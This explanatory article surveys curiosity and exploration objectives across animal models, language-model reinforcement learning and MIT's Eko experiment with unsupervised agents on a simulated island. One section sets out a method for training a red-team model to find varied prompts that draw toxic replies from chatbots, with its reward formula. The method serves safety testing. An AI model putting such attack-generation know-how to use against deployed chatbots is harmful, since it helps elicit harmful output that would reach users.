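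The researchers compared 3M-Progress with four other objectives: ICM, RND, disagreement among several models, and a form of learning progress. Agents trained on those four eventually swam all the time or rested all the time. Only agents trained on 3M-Progress kept switching between the two, and their switches most closely matched recordings from 11 fish.

It also matched brain activity best. The recordings covered about 130,000 neurons and 130,000 astrocytes, which are supporting cells that help a fish stop swimming when its efforts fail. The team paired each recorded cell with the most similar unit in the agent's network. The paired units explained nearly as much of the variation in a fish's brain activity as another real fish's activity could.

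The result is impressive for a network that was never trained on fish data, but the test was narrow. The researchers compared average activity around one kind of event, and different fish responded to that event almost identically. A network unit that rises or falls at the right moment could therefore match many cells.

The objective was also closely tailored to the behaviour. The agent's fixed memory came from an earlier stage of training, in which a designed reward taught it to swim back to its position and then rest, although Carnegie Mellon University's *What a Virtual Zebrafish Can Teach Us About Autonomous AI* says the virtual fish behaved like a real one "without any prior training." A penalty for effort later gave the agent another reason to try resting. Reece Keller credits the fixed memory for the model's success and argues that animal intelligence depends on many such built-in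 expectations. That may well be true, but the four rival objectives had no such memory, so the comparison doesn't show how they would have done with one.

### Predicting which way a fly will turn

Kutscher and colleagues, including several of the zebrafish researchers, compared far more objectives in their fruit-fly study. They relied on an earlier experiment in which real flies walked on a ball in darkness. Activity in one region of a fly's brain predicted somewhat better than chance whether the fly would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later.

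The team trained a simulated fly separately on each of 20 intrinsic objectives, with no extrinsic reward. Every tenth of a second, the fly chose one of seven ready-made actions, such as walking forward, turning hard left or grooming. After 50 million choices, the team put it on a virtual ball in the dark and recorded nine half-hour runs, to match the nine real flies. They tried to predict its turns from its network's activity, and separately from its earlier movements. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

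| | Turns predicted from internal activity | Turns predicted from earlier movement |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% |

Nine of the 20 objectives produced flies that never turned or turned in only one direction. Others, such as MAX, produced movement that was far too regular, with 92.2% of turns predictable from earlier movement alone.

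Kutscher and colleagues consider DIAYN the best match. Internal activity predicted turns about 1.1 times as well as movement did, both in real flies and with DIAYN. But Never Give Up was closer to the flies in the raw percentages, and DIAYN's turns were much more predictable than the flies' turns. The case for DIAYN therefore depends heavily on judging the match by the ratio rather than by the raw percentages.

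Other evidence supports it more directly. Some real flies mostly turn left and others mostly turn right, and DIAYN's nine runs, each with a different skill, varied similarly. An untrained version of DIAYN and another skill-learning method with the same schedule of skills both varied much less, so the variety came from what DIAYN had learned. DIAYN's network also contained a pair of signals whose difference correlated with turning (0.15) and whose sum correlated with forward speed (0.41). In flies, the two sides of the brain region showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.19 and 0.43.

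The simulated fly keeps the same skill for the whole run, and the skill's label is one of its network's inputs. If that skill usually turns left, a left turn is a good prediction at any time, so these results don't mean that the fly plans its turns ten seconds ahead. The researchers interpret the signal in much the same way, as a sign of a lasting strategy rather than a particular planned movement.

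### What a good fit means for building machines

An objective that reproduces an animal's behaviour may explain it, but other objectives may fit equally well. When Gruaz and colleagues calculated their six rewards for an agent moving at random, surprise and information gain had a correlation of at least 0.87 while the agent was still learning. Researchers could easily mistake one for the other in an experiment. A designer who chose surprise by mistake would eventually have an agent that spent its time in the random room.

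Even a correct explanation of how an animal explores may be a poor design for a machine. Giving up saves a trapped fish energy, but a search robot that stops whenever its first efforts fail might never find the way out. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly keeps to one strategy because its brain is small, and that the population explores the area collectively. A designer with a thousand cheap robots might copy that arrangement, but a single robot that copied one fly could use the same strategy, such as always turning left, for the whole search.

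## Curiosity in the training and testing of language models

Teaching a language model to solve mathematics problems is much like teaching an agent to open the combination lock. The model writes a long solution one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a program checks only the final answer. Researchers call this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A wrong answer gets the same reward whether the mistake came in the first line or the last.

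A common training method, GRPO, has the model write a group of solutions to each problem and compares their rewards. Solution $i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and solutions with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose the model writes eight solutions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If two are correct, those two get an advantage of 1.73 each and the other six get −0.58 each. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get no correct solution in 92% of groups of eight.

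In *ExTra*, Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026) point out that easy problems also give almost no training signal when every solution in a group is correct, and that the model tends to settle on a few ways of reasoning. This limits what the model can learn, because training can only reinforce solutions that it writes.

Researchers detect the narrowing with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@16 of 50%. A model that solves each problem 10% of the time has a pass@1 of only 10% but a pass@16 of 81%, so further training has correct solutions to learn from on many more problems.

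Most earlier curiosity objectives need changes before they suit language models. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the state is the text so far, and each action adds a token to it. A world model would have nothing to learn, because the result of every action is certain. Counting how often each state has occurred doesn't help much either, since almost every long solution is a text the model has never written before. Researchers therefore have to decide what makes one solution more surprising or novel than another.

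### Rewarding the model's own uncertainty

In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) first tried counting solutions by turning each one into a short code, as Tang and colleagues had done with Atari images, but most solutions got the same code or a neighbouring one. Their method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration, instead gives the model two bonuses based on its uncertainty.

The first bonus measures how unlikely the model considered its own solution. For a solution $o$ with $T$ tokens, written in response to question $q$, it is

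$$B_{\text{actor}} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log \pi(o_t \mid o_{<t}, q)$$

This is the logarithm of perplexity, a standard measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Since a model could increase it by writing nonsense, CDE limits the bonus to a fraction of the ordinary reward $r$:

$$\tilde r = r + \omega_t \min\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\; \alpha B_{\text{actor}}\right)$$

Here $\omega_t$ is a weight that usually falls during training, $\kappa$ sets the limit, and $\alpha$ scales the bonus. Suppose $\omega_t$ and $\alpha$ are 1, $\kappa$ is 2, and a wrong answer has a reward of −1. If the model gives every token a probability of 0.9, the bonus is 0.11. If it gives every token 0.5, the bonus reaches its limit of 0.5.

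| | Confident solution | Uncertain solution |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.11 | 1.50 |
| Wrong | −0.89 | −0.50 |

The model gains most from unusual solutions that work and loses most from confident mistakes. But it loses less from an incoherent wrong solution than from a confident one. Yang and colleagues warn that such bonuses can reward surprising wording as if it were useful exploration.

The second bonus works with PPO, which trains a critic to predict the reward from a partly written solution. CDE gives the critic several output heads, trains each on a different sample of the data, and rewards the model where their predictions $\hat V_j$ differ:

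$$B_{\text{critic}} = \text{std}\big(\hat V_1, \ldots, \hat V_K\big)$$

If four heads predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the bonus is 0.22. This bonus resembles the reward for disagreement among world models, except that the heads predict whether the solution will succeed instead of what will happen next. The average disagreement among the heads fell during training, as a count bonus would.

Dai and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, and tested it on four sets of mathematics problems. The perplexity bonus raised GRPO's average score from 48.2% to 50.6%. The critic bonus raised PPO's average from 46.5% to 48.6% with 16 heads, but made almost no difference with two. On two sets from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), the perplexity bonus added about 2.5 points, which is less than one extra problem per attempt at a 30-problem set.

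The effect of the bonus depended on its timing. When its weight was constant, the average stayed at 48.2%, the same as without a bonus. The best schedule kept exploration strong early on and then removed the bonus abruptly.

The perplexity bonus also had the useful side effect of keeping the model more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones. Under plain GRPO, the model gradually became equally confident in both.

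### Rewarding different correct solutions

ExTra measures novelty by comparing solutions with each other. A separate model turns each solution into a list of numbers $z$ meant to capture its meaning, and the bonus depends on the most similar solution $z'$ in a memory of other solutions to the same problem:

$$r^{\text{int}} = \begin{cases} 1 - \max_{z'} \cos(z, z') & \text{if the answer is correct} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

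A correct solution receives a bonus of 0.1 if its closest match has a similarity of 0.9, and 0.4 if the similarity is 0.6. The algorithm adds this bonus to the advantage, so a group of correct solutions can still provide a training signal.

The bonus is always zero on hard problems where no solution in a group is correct. In these cases, ExTra takes a partial solution that the model wrote with relatively little uncertainty and has the model continue from there, much as Go-Explore returns to a promising place before exploring.

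On six sets of mathematics problems, ExTra raised the average pass@1 of Qwen3-1.7B from 47.1% with GRPO to 52.0%, and pass@16 from 66.4% to 73.2%. The novelty bonus alone accounted for 4 points of each gain. Returning to partial solutions without the bonus raised pass@1 slightly but lowered pass@16. On a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, the gains were smaller, at 1.0 points for pass@1 and 2.6 for pass@16.

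Hu and colleagues also replaced their measure of novelty with the model's surprise at its own solution, a signal similar to CDE's. Average pass@16 fell from 73.2% to 67.9%. With five times the usual weight on novelty, it fell to 60.9%, well below plain GRPO.

*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) rewards solutions that are both correct and unlikely according to a frozen copy of the model saved before reinforcement learning. Because the copy is frozen, the measure of novelty does not drift as the model learns.

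Restricting the bonus to correct answers does not always prevent harm. In *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, Punjwani and Goldblum (2026) added an RND bonus to DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. Only correct solutions received the bonus, yet mathematics scores fell slightly on all three models they tested. They also report lower scores than before training on tests of general knowledge, logic and following instructions, a decline that a program for checking mathematics answers can't detect.

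Their alternative, ExpDis, confines the novelty bonus to separate copies of the model:

1. One or more explorers train on correctness and novelty.
2. A filter keeps the shortest correct solution to each problem, and discards any that run too long or repeat themselves.
3. A student copy learns to imitate up to 500 of these solutions.
4. The student then trains on correctness alone, and becomes the starting point for the next round.

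The table gives the average pass@1 on five sets of mathematics problems, in percent:

| Model | Before training | DAPO | DAPO with novelty bonus | DAPO, four times as long | ExpDis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 43.4 | 45.6 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 61.1 | 62.6 | 62.2 | 63.6 | 66.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 28.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 30.9 | 34.8 |

ExpDis needed both the filter and the final training on correctness. With either one removed, Qwen3-1.7B did slightly worse than with DAPO on the one AIME set used for this test.

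Results conflict on whether adding novelty directly to a model's reward helps. ExTra improved on GRPO by doing this, but adding RND to DAPO made it worse. The two teams used different measures of novelty, training algorithms and amounts of training, so the experiments don't show which difference mattered. Yang and colleagues note that nobody has compared the main curiosity bonuses for language models on a shared benchmark.

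All these gains are modest, and they come from models with at most 4 billion parameters, far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. A stronger model may already know many ways to solve a problem, so a bonus might help it less. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) hints at this with an agent that searched for documents to answer questions. A bonus for retrieving an unusual set of documents brought no benefit over the task reward alone, although a hardware conflict stopped that training run at 700 of 1,000 steps.

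### Is producing varied answers curiosity?

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, argue in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) that "curiosity" is the wrong word for methods like CDE. They say that today's language-model agents explore "stochastically". A model's weights are fixed while it is in use, so raising the randomness of its output or searching through many candidate answers changes which answers it produces but does not improve its predictions about the world.

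They reserve the term "curious agent" for a system that does four things:

1. It predicts how its environment will respond to its actions.
2. It improves those predictions from what it observes during the current episode.
3. It chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them.
4. It keeps what it has learned after the observations have left its context window, the limited text a model can process at once.

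An *open-ended* curious agent must also choose what to investigate. If it had many hypotheses about a new material, it would work out what each one predicts, run the experiment that best distinguishes between them, and use the result to choose the next experiment, rather than test the hypotheses in any order.

CDE fails the first condition because perplexity measures a model's uncertainty about its own writing. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that the resulting variety can be useful, for example by making a search less likely to get stuck. They also argue that storing notes or skills is not enough unless the agent scores its predictions and uses the results to decide what to try.

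The team partly accepts the objection that a language model does learn from its context. In-context learning can meet the first two conditions, but it does not by itself make an agent seek informative observations, and the model loses what it has learned once the text is gone. The in-context rewards that Elmoznino and colleagues studied address the third condition but not the fourth.

For evidence that agents can observe without learning, the paper cites *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* by Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026), who put complete solutions to tasks where agents would find them, under obvious names, and recorded whether the agents used them. On a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79–81% of runs but opened or ran it in only 37–50%. On everyday tasks such as managing email, the model gpt-oss-120b saw a description of a command that would return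 the full solution in 97.5% of attempts but used the command in 0.5%.

More reasoning made agents more likely to use the solution. On the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b used it in 11% of runs with low reasoning effort and 37% with high effort. Instructions to explore first also made agents more likely to use the solution, and improved performance on the original tasks. Training on a narrow set of tasks made agents less likely to use a solution they had found.

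These results show that the agents often failed to follow up on something useful, though a model might also avoid a ready-made solution because using it looks like cheating. The experiment did not measure whether the agents' predictions improved, which the definition of a curious agent requires. The models were also weaker than the best available by late 2026.

The definition is stricter than most earlier uses of the word. It would exclude an agent rewarded by visit counts, because such an agent makes no predictions. The dispute is therefore partly about terminology, but Amayuelas and colleagues also propose tests that could settle particular cases. Researchers could, for example, check the third condition by offering an agent two actions that are equally useful for its task and seeing whether it prefers the more informative one. They could check the fourth by clearing the agent's context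 to see whether its predictions remain accurate, then clearing its stored memory as well to see whether the predictions get worse.

WorldLLM, one of the few systems said to meet all four conditions, keeps a set of hypotheses, stated in words, about how its environment works. It revises them after each round of observations and seeks out situations that they predict badly, without changing its language model's weights.

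### Training without any reward

In experiments published around 1930, Hugh Blodgett and Edward Tolman found that rats that had explored a maze without food later learned to reach food there unusually quickly. Tolman called this latent learning. In *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect in language models.

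They had models write groups of solutions but did not check the answers. GRPO normally gives better solutions a higher advantage. The researchers instead set every advantage to 1, trained the model on all its solutions, and introduced ordinary rewards in a second stage. These are average scores on six sets of mathematics problems, in percent:

| Model | Before training | Unrewarded only | Rewarded only | Unrewarded, then rewarded |
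|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

The unrewarded stage added 0.4 to 3.1 points to the final result for all six models the team tested on mathematics. The list of settings gives 500 steps for each kind of training, so the two-stage models may have trained for longer, which could explain the gain. The table reports each model's best average during training, which makes small differences less reliable.

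The larger gains from unrewarded training alone need an explanation, since the model received no information about which answers were right. Xiong and colleagues prove that performance improves, but only by assuming that the model has already shifted towards better tokens compared with a fixed reference model.

A simpler possible explanation is that the training formula divides each solution's contribution by its length. Each token in a short solution therefore counts for more, and the model initially learns to write shorter solutions. Without this division, making every solution more likely would have no effect on average, because the model already writes the likelier ones more often. Shorter solutions could help a model that rambles or runs out of space. On one set of school-level problems, Llama-3.1-8B rose from 23.0% to 64.4% without any checking, which suggests that it could already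 solve many of them but often failed to give a usable answer.

The comparison with rats is loose, because a rat in a maze sees places it has never been, while these models only reread their own solutions to mathematics problems. They also received no reward for novelty or surprise, so the method has little to do with curiosity in any of the senses described so far. The researchers also found gains on tasks that involve operating apps and websites, especially for a 3-billion-parameter model. A 7-billion-parameter model improved less and got worse on some tasks.

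### Finding more ways to make a chatbot fail

Variety is easier to justify when the aim is to find as many different failures as possible. Before releasing a chatbot, developers often have a "red team" look for prompts that make it produce harmful text. They can also train another language model to do some of this work by rewarding it for each prompt that succeeds. But once that model finds a few prompts that work, it tends to repeat them and miss other weaknesses.

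Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, added a reward for novelty. At MIT, they trained a tester $\pi$ to write a prompt $x$, sent the prompt to the chatbot, and used a classifier to score how toxic the reply $y$ was. The tester learns to maximise the average of

$$R(y) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \lambda_E \log \pi(x) + \lambda_1 B_{\text{words}}(x) + \lambda_2 B_{\text{meaning}}(x)$$

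The first term, $R(y)$, is the toxicity score. The second keeps the tester close to an ordinary language model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that it doesn't write gibberish. The third rewards randomness. The last two reward prompts that differ from all the earlier ones:

- **Different words:** $B_{\text{words}}$ is higher when the prompt shares fewer short sequences of words with earlier prompts.
- **Different meaning:** $B_{\text{meaning}} = -\sum_{x'} \cos\big(\phi(x), \phi(x')\big)$, where $\phi$ turns a prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and $x'$ runs over the earlier prompts.

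The researchers included both because a tester could change the wording of a prompt without changing its meaning. Randomness alone is not enough, since a tester can choose at random among prompts it has already used.

They estimated coverage by measuring how much the prompts that produced toxic replies differed in wording and meaning, at several thresholds of toxicity. When the target was GPT-2 continuing film reviews, the curious tester was about as successful as ordinary reinforcement learning but found much more varied prompts. On tasks where the target followed instructions, it was more successful and its prompts were more varied. It also found prompts that produced toxic replies from LLaMA2, even though that model's developers had trained it extensively to avoid such replies.

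A rival method rewarded the tester for getting varied replies from the chatbot. Its prompts were less diverse, because a tester can get varied replies without trying new prompts.

Variety is only a partial measure of coverage, since nobody knows the full set of prompts that would make a chatbot fail. The method also can't find failures that its classifier doesn't detect, which in this case means anything other than hateful or toxic language. The target models are now old, but the same rewards would work with a newer chatbot and a classifier for a different kind of harm.

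### Language models as judges of what is interesting

An agent that seeks novelty or learning progress can end up doing trivial activities. For example, an agent that has learned to collect one piece of wood can make progress at collecting two, then three, without learning much that is different. Jenny Zhang, Joel Lehman, Kenneth Stanley and Jeff Clune addressed this problem in *OMNI* (2023), a paper led from the University of British Columbia. They argued that language models have absorbed a sense of what people find interesting from the enormous amount of text people have written.

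OMNI trains an agent mainly on tasks that it can currently learn and that are interestingly different from those it already does well. It measures learning progress to find tasks the agent can learn, and asks a language model which tasks would be interestingly different. In simulated worlds, including Crafter, agents trained this way did better than agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone. MAGELLAN instead uses a language model to predict where the agent will make progress.

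OMNI needs tasks described in words, but *SENSEI* (Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues, 2025) is designed for agents that see only images. A model that understands both images and text picks the more interesting image in each of many pairs. SENSEI uses these choices to train a reward function, so the agent doesn't have to consult that model at every step. The agent also learns a world model and seeks situations that are both interesting and uncertain. In video games and a simulated robot workspace, it discovered more meaningful interactions, such as using objects, than agents guided by uncertainty alone.

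Amayuelas and colleagues consider SENSEI a good example of curiosity directed at an environment, because the agent acts to improve its predictions and keeps the improvements in its world model. But they point out that SENSEI's measure of what is interesting is fixed before exploration begins. An agent guided by such a fixed measure may overlook something important that people have never found interesting, or that looks dull in a picture.

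### Deciding when to watch and when to act

An agent that can judge what is worth learning must still decide how to learn it. Language models get most of their knowledge from text that other people wrote, while most of the curious agents described so far learn only from their own actions. Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik proposed combining the two in March 2026, in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*. Their design has three parts:

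- **System A** learns by observation, for example by predicting what happens next in a video.
- **System B** learns by acting and seeing the results.
- **System M** is a controller that switches between them, using signals generated inside the system.

Suppose a robot has to learn to open an unfamiliar box. By watching a person do it, the robot could learn which side opens and avoid many failed attempts. But it can't learn how hard to pull by watching, so at some point it should try for itself. If it keeps failing, it may learn more by watching again. Engineers currently make most of these decisions about when to watch and when to try, by choosing the training data and deciding when one stage of training ends and the next begins.

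The proposal draws on how people and animals learn, and describes an architecture rather than a working system. To build the controller, researchers would need a signal for which mode will teach the system more. Prediction error could keep the system watching static, and learning progress is hard to estimate for an activity it has not yet tried. The controller would also have to compare the risks, since a failed attempt, unlike watching, can break the box.

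## Language-model agents left without a task

A language model can explore an unfamiliar place without a curiosity reward. Its training has taught it how to continue from almost any situation, so if someone gives it a body, a place to keep notes and a prompt to carry on, it will act. In 2026 Cloos and colleagues at MIT tried this with 13 copies of an agent they called Eko, each alone on its own copy of a simulated island. No formula scored the agents' observations for novelty, surprise or learning. The underlying model's weights stayed fixed, so anything an agent learned had to go into its notes.

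### The island and the notes

Eko is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, running the model Claude Opus 4.7 and connected to a simulated body. It receives the name, position, size, orientation and colour of every object on the island as text, and sees no images. Its six commands are move to a position, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw.

The island that Cloos and colleagues built measures 110 metres, according to the project's website. It has flat-topped hills, including one called the Peak and a taller one called the Spire, as well as twelve small cubes, a rock and a ring. If the rock hits something hard enough, up to eight new cubes appear. The team added this rule to see whether the agents would find it. An object that falls into the sea is gone until the next reset.

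Each run lasted 30 hours of real time. Every hour, the team's software returned the objects to their starting positions and opened a new session with the model, so the agent kept nothing except a folder of files. Two of these files served as its memory, one a diary of what had happened and the other a record of facts and techniques. After a reset, the model's prompt included all the facts and techniques but only a one-sentence summary of each diary entry. The agent could also write programs and save them in the folder.

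Cloos and colleagues reset the agents every hour because, in longer sessions, the agents became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. This slowdown partly answers the paper's question of what a capable agent does when nobody tells it what to do.

### What the agents were told

The agents had no assigned task, but they had many instructions. The system prompt addressed the model as a being living in its own world and instructed it to adopt the persona in SOUL.md. That file described the persona, Eko, as naturally curious, easily bored, fond of exploring and learning, and unwilling to act blindly. It also allowed jokes and swearing. Each session began with the message "Begin". Whenever the model ended its turn, it received an automatic reply: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

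According to a caption in the MIT paper, the team asked the agent "to be curious and to explore." Digital Trends' *What does an AI agent do when it's left alone* understated this, saying the agents had no instructions on what to do next. *AI krabi prozkoumávali svůj virtuální svět. Chovali se jako zvídavé děti*, a report from Czech public television's ČT24, overstated it by describing the agents' main task as working out how the island functioned.

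To see how much the persona mattered, the researchers ran five more agents without it. The shortened system prompt mentioned only the folder, the fact that it would persist, and how to reach the island. These agents took up about the same range of activities as the original 13, so the persona probably wasn't what made the agents active, although five runs could easily miss a moderate difference. The researchers compared the two groups by checking which activities from a fixed list appeared in the agents' notes, which can miss differences between activities that share a label. They also used the transcripts to make a timeline of how each of the five agents spent its 30 hours.

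The five agents still had the automatic message and the memory files, which contained quite detailed advice. The file for facts and techniques included instructions to separate what the agent had verified from what it suspected, and to note the strength of the evidence for each hypothesis and what would confirm or refute it. An agent that follows this advice will look rather like a scientist, so we would need runs with empty memory files to know how much of that behaviour the model would produce by itself.

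Changing the model made a much bigger difference. The team gave the full instructions, including the persona, to five agents running GPT-5.5 and five running Kimi K2.6. Only one GPT-5.5 agent reported building a tower, no Kimi agent reported laying out a pattern on the ground, and only one of the ten reported reaching the Spire. The GPT-5.5 agents spent more of their time resting or editing files.

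These agents also ran in different coding assistants, Codex and Kimi Code, each with its own default prompt and tools, so the experiment can't separate the model's effect from the software's. Differences in note-taking may also explain some of the gap, because the team extracted these lists of activities from the agents' notes, and the GPT-5.5 agents' notes grew more slowly. But separate timelines based on the agents' actions also showed the GPT-5.5 agents doing less in the world.

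### Thirty hours on the island

The paper follows one run, agent 9, most closely. In its first hour, agent 9 tried and failed to climb the Spire, whose top is 20 metres up. The agent can jump about 6.7 metres high, so even from Summit, the 10-metre platform beside the Spire, it would fall about 3.3 metres short.

The agent had written in its notes that it couldn't place the rock anywhere. It tried again at a greater height, and the command worked. The rock is about 2.1 metres high and each cube adds 0.75. With the rock and one cube stacked on Summit, a jump reaches 19.5 metres, which is too low. With two cubes, it reaches 20.3, which is enough. The agent can carry only one object at a time, so it had to climb once for each part of the stack. It reached the top in its second hour.

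It then found that it could make new cubes by throwing the rock, and spent most of an hour spelling EKO on the ground with 31 of them. In the fifth hour it accidentally threw the ring into the sea and built a heart out of cubes as a memorial. The ring came back after the reset, and the agent later used it as a basketball hoop. It also tried to wear the ring, but the Place command could not put an object where the agent was standing. So it left the ring at the point where agents reappear after falling off the island, walked off the edge, and came back inside the ring.

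From hour 15 on, agent 9 mostly laid patterns on the ground, a new one each hour. It made a sundial, several stars and an octagon, then constellations such as Orion and Cassiopeia.

The other runs started from the same position with the same files but went differently. Eight of the 13 agents reached the Spire, the earliest in its second hour and the last in its thirtieth. Four built a tower of at least ten blocks. Agent 12 drew figures on the ground and never climbed anything. For one figure, a Christmas tree, it wrote a program that steered its body around the cubes it had already placed and retried failed placements.

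Agents sometimes did nothing. After finishing a spiral galaxy, agent 9 wrote that it was resting on the galaxy's edge, then answered a series of automatic messages with a single full stop each.

### Four signs of play

Cloos and colleagues compared the recordings with older theories of play in people and animals, and looked for four signs:

- **Rules of the agent's own making.** Agent 1 built a monument, placed eight cubes around it and hopped from one to the next without touching the ground. The philosopher Bernard Suits considered the voluntary acceptance of unnecessary obstacles essential to playing a game.
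- **Repetition with variation.** In each of 25 consecutive sessions, agent 12 looked through its list of earlier figures and built one that was missing, such as an anchor, a butterfly or a sailboat. The biologist Gordon Burghardt includes repetition that does not become rigid among his five criteria for play in animals.
- **Make-believe.** Agent 10 arranged its cubes as a clock face. When the real time reached 16:00, it walked to the four o'clock position and stood there as the hour hand.
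- **Goals held lightly.** Agent 1 carried the ring up the Spire as a decoration and found that it wouldn't fit. It tried Summit, where the ring didn't fit either, and then settled for a lower hill.

The paper's best example of an activity pursued for its own sake is a juggling record. Agent 10 had written a program to juggle two blocks, and it built a monument to mark the ten cycles it believed it had completed. It then ran the program for 50 cycles. The program reported no failed catches, but the whole run took 2.4 seconds, less than the 2.6 seconds or so that a single throw takes to go up and come down. The agent worked out that it had been grabbing each block again within about 80 milliseconds of letting go, so only the first cycle was real.

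The agent withdrew its claim to a record, although nobody else was tracking its results. It then added a wait between cycles. A wait of 1.4 seconds was too short, but with 2.4 seconds it completed ten real cycles in 30.7 seconds. Under its instructions, it couldn't delete the original diary entry, so it added a correction and rewrote the recipe in its other file.

Some of these signs are largely due to the setup. The hourly reset erased everything the agents had built, so an agent that wanted to build anything had to start again, and its notes listed what it had made before. An agent that stops when it finishes a project and is then told to do whatever it wants will also tend to move from project to project. We can't tell from its behavior whether it is only weakly committed to its goals or is responding to the message.

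To measure play, the researchers had Claude Opus 5 read transcripts with the model names removed and rate each episode from 0 to 100 on each of the four signs. Over ten hours, the Opus 4.7 agents accumulated about five times as many points as agents running Haiku 4.5, a smaller Claude model, with Sonnet 4.5 in between. These are totals over all episodes, so an agent with more episodes could score higher even if its episodes were no more playful.

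A separate search of 23 full runs with models from three companies found 682 episodes that showed at least one of the signs. Opus 4.7 agents averaged 38 episodes each, Kimi agents 22 and GPT-5.5 agents 15. The judge's instructions were to count only physical activity on the island, and to report nothing if it found nothing. This should have kept it from counting talk as play, but it still had to decide what qualified as make-believe or an unnecessary rule. Claude Opus 4.7 had also labelled the activities, so in much of the analysis Claude models were judging Claude agents. Human ratings of a sample of these episodes would show how much this matters.

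Eunice Yiu, a cognitive scientist at Berkeley, was impressed by the behaviour but wanted more evidence about the cognitive processes behind it. She told MIT Technology Review that the models might be playing but that the paper doesn't show that they are, according to UNN's *AI agents were left alone without any tasks*.

The paper's position partly matches hers. It describes the agents' behaviour without identifying the mechanism that produces it, and leaves open whether the agents enjoy anything. Nathan Cloos went further in his interview with ČT24, arguing that the agents' play shares some causal mechanisms with that of people and animals because it made the agents better at later tasks.

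That argument has a gap. The later tests can show that an agent's notes help it, but an agent following orders could have written the same notes. Cloos and colleagues also argue that the agents can't just be replaying examples from their training, because they learned facts about an island that was new to them. This is convincing for the facts but less so for the play, since people have written at length about bowling, memorials and constellations. An agent could learn the island's physics from experience and still take its ideas about what to do there from human writing.

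### Did the thirty hours teach them anything?

After the 30 hours, each agent got four assigned tasks, with one hour and a newly reset island for each task. The team compared these agents with 13 new ones that had the same model and instructions but no notes from the island.

| Task | After 30 hours on the island | Fresh copies |
|---|---|---|
| Build as many five-block towers as possible | 8 of 13 built more than two; the best built 16 | 2 of 13 built more than two; the best built 6 |
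| Get objects onto the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire quickly without climbing | 3 of 13 failed | More than half failed |
| Build the tallest single tower | About the same | About the same |

The island starts with twelve cubes, enough for only two five-block towers, so an agent that builds a third must have learned to make more. If experience made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least as large as 8 of 13 agents against 2 of 13, in either direction, about 4% of the time. For groups this small, that is fairly good evidence that experience made a difference, but we shouldn't read much into the exact numbers.

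Experienced agents did no better than fresh copies at building the tallest tower. Two of them managed only four blocks, fewer than any fresh copy. Cloos and colleagues suggest that experience didn't help because an agent can learn the necessary skill within the hour.

To find out whether the notes were responsible, the researchers removed every mention of one piece of knowledge from an agent's files. They then ran the edited and unedited versions five times each on all four tasks. They did this with three agents:

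- **Agent 2 lost the trick of making cubes with the rock.** Its average fell from six towers to two, and its results on the other three tasks did not change.
- **Agent 1 lost the trick of throwing while jumping.** Its time to land a block on the Spire rose from 60 seconds to 19 minutes. However, it got *more* objects onto the Spire, apparently because it went back to carrying them up and placing them, which is slower but more reliable.
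- **Agent 7 lost a false belief.** Its notes claimed that the Place command could not stack blocks reliably and that it should throw them into position instead. Without this advice, it built taller towers.

This is the strongest part of the study because it links a particular sentence in a file to a particular ability. That is much harder with a neural network that stores what it learns in its weights. But the researchers chose the three agents themselves, and the five runs of each agent all test the same set of notes, so they don't count as independent histories. With five runs on each side, the statistical test they used cannot give a two-sided probability below about 0.8%, even if every run of one version beats every run of the other. A strict correction for the study's twelve comparisons would require 0.4%, so no comparison could meet it. The results are still believable, mainly because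 the largest effects appeared in the tasks where one would expect them.

### When the notes are wrong

A single bad note can seriously hinder an agent, as it did with Agent 12. Early on, the agent measured a jump as raising its body by about two centimetres. It marked this as verified, called climbing a dead end and advised its future self not to waste time on it. The other 12 agents all recorded that they could reach higher platforms by combining a jump with a movement.

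Agent 12 read its own advice at the start of every session and never got onto a platform in 30 hours. It also stayed on the ground in the later tests, even though one of them required objects on top of the Spire. The memory file included an instruction to rewrite a belief as soon as the agent disproved it, but an agent that believes jumping is useless has no reason to test that belief again.

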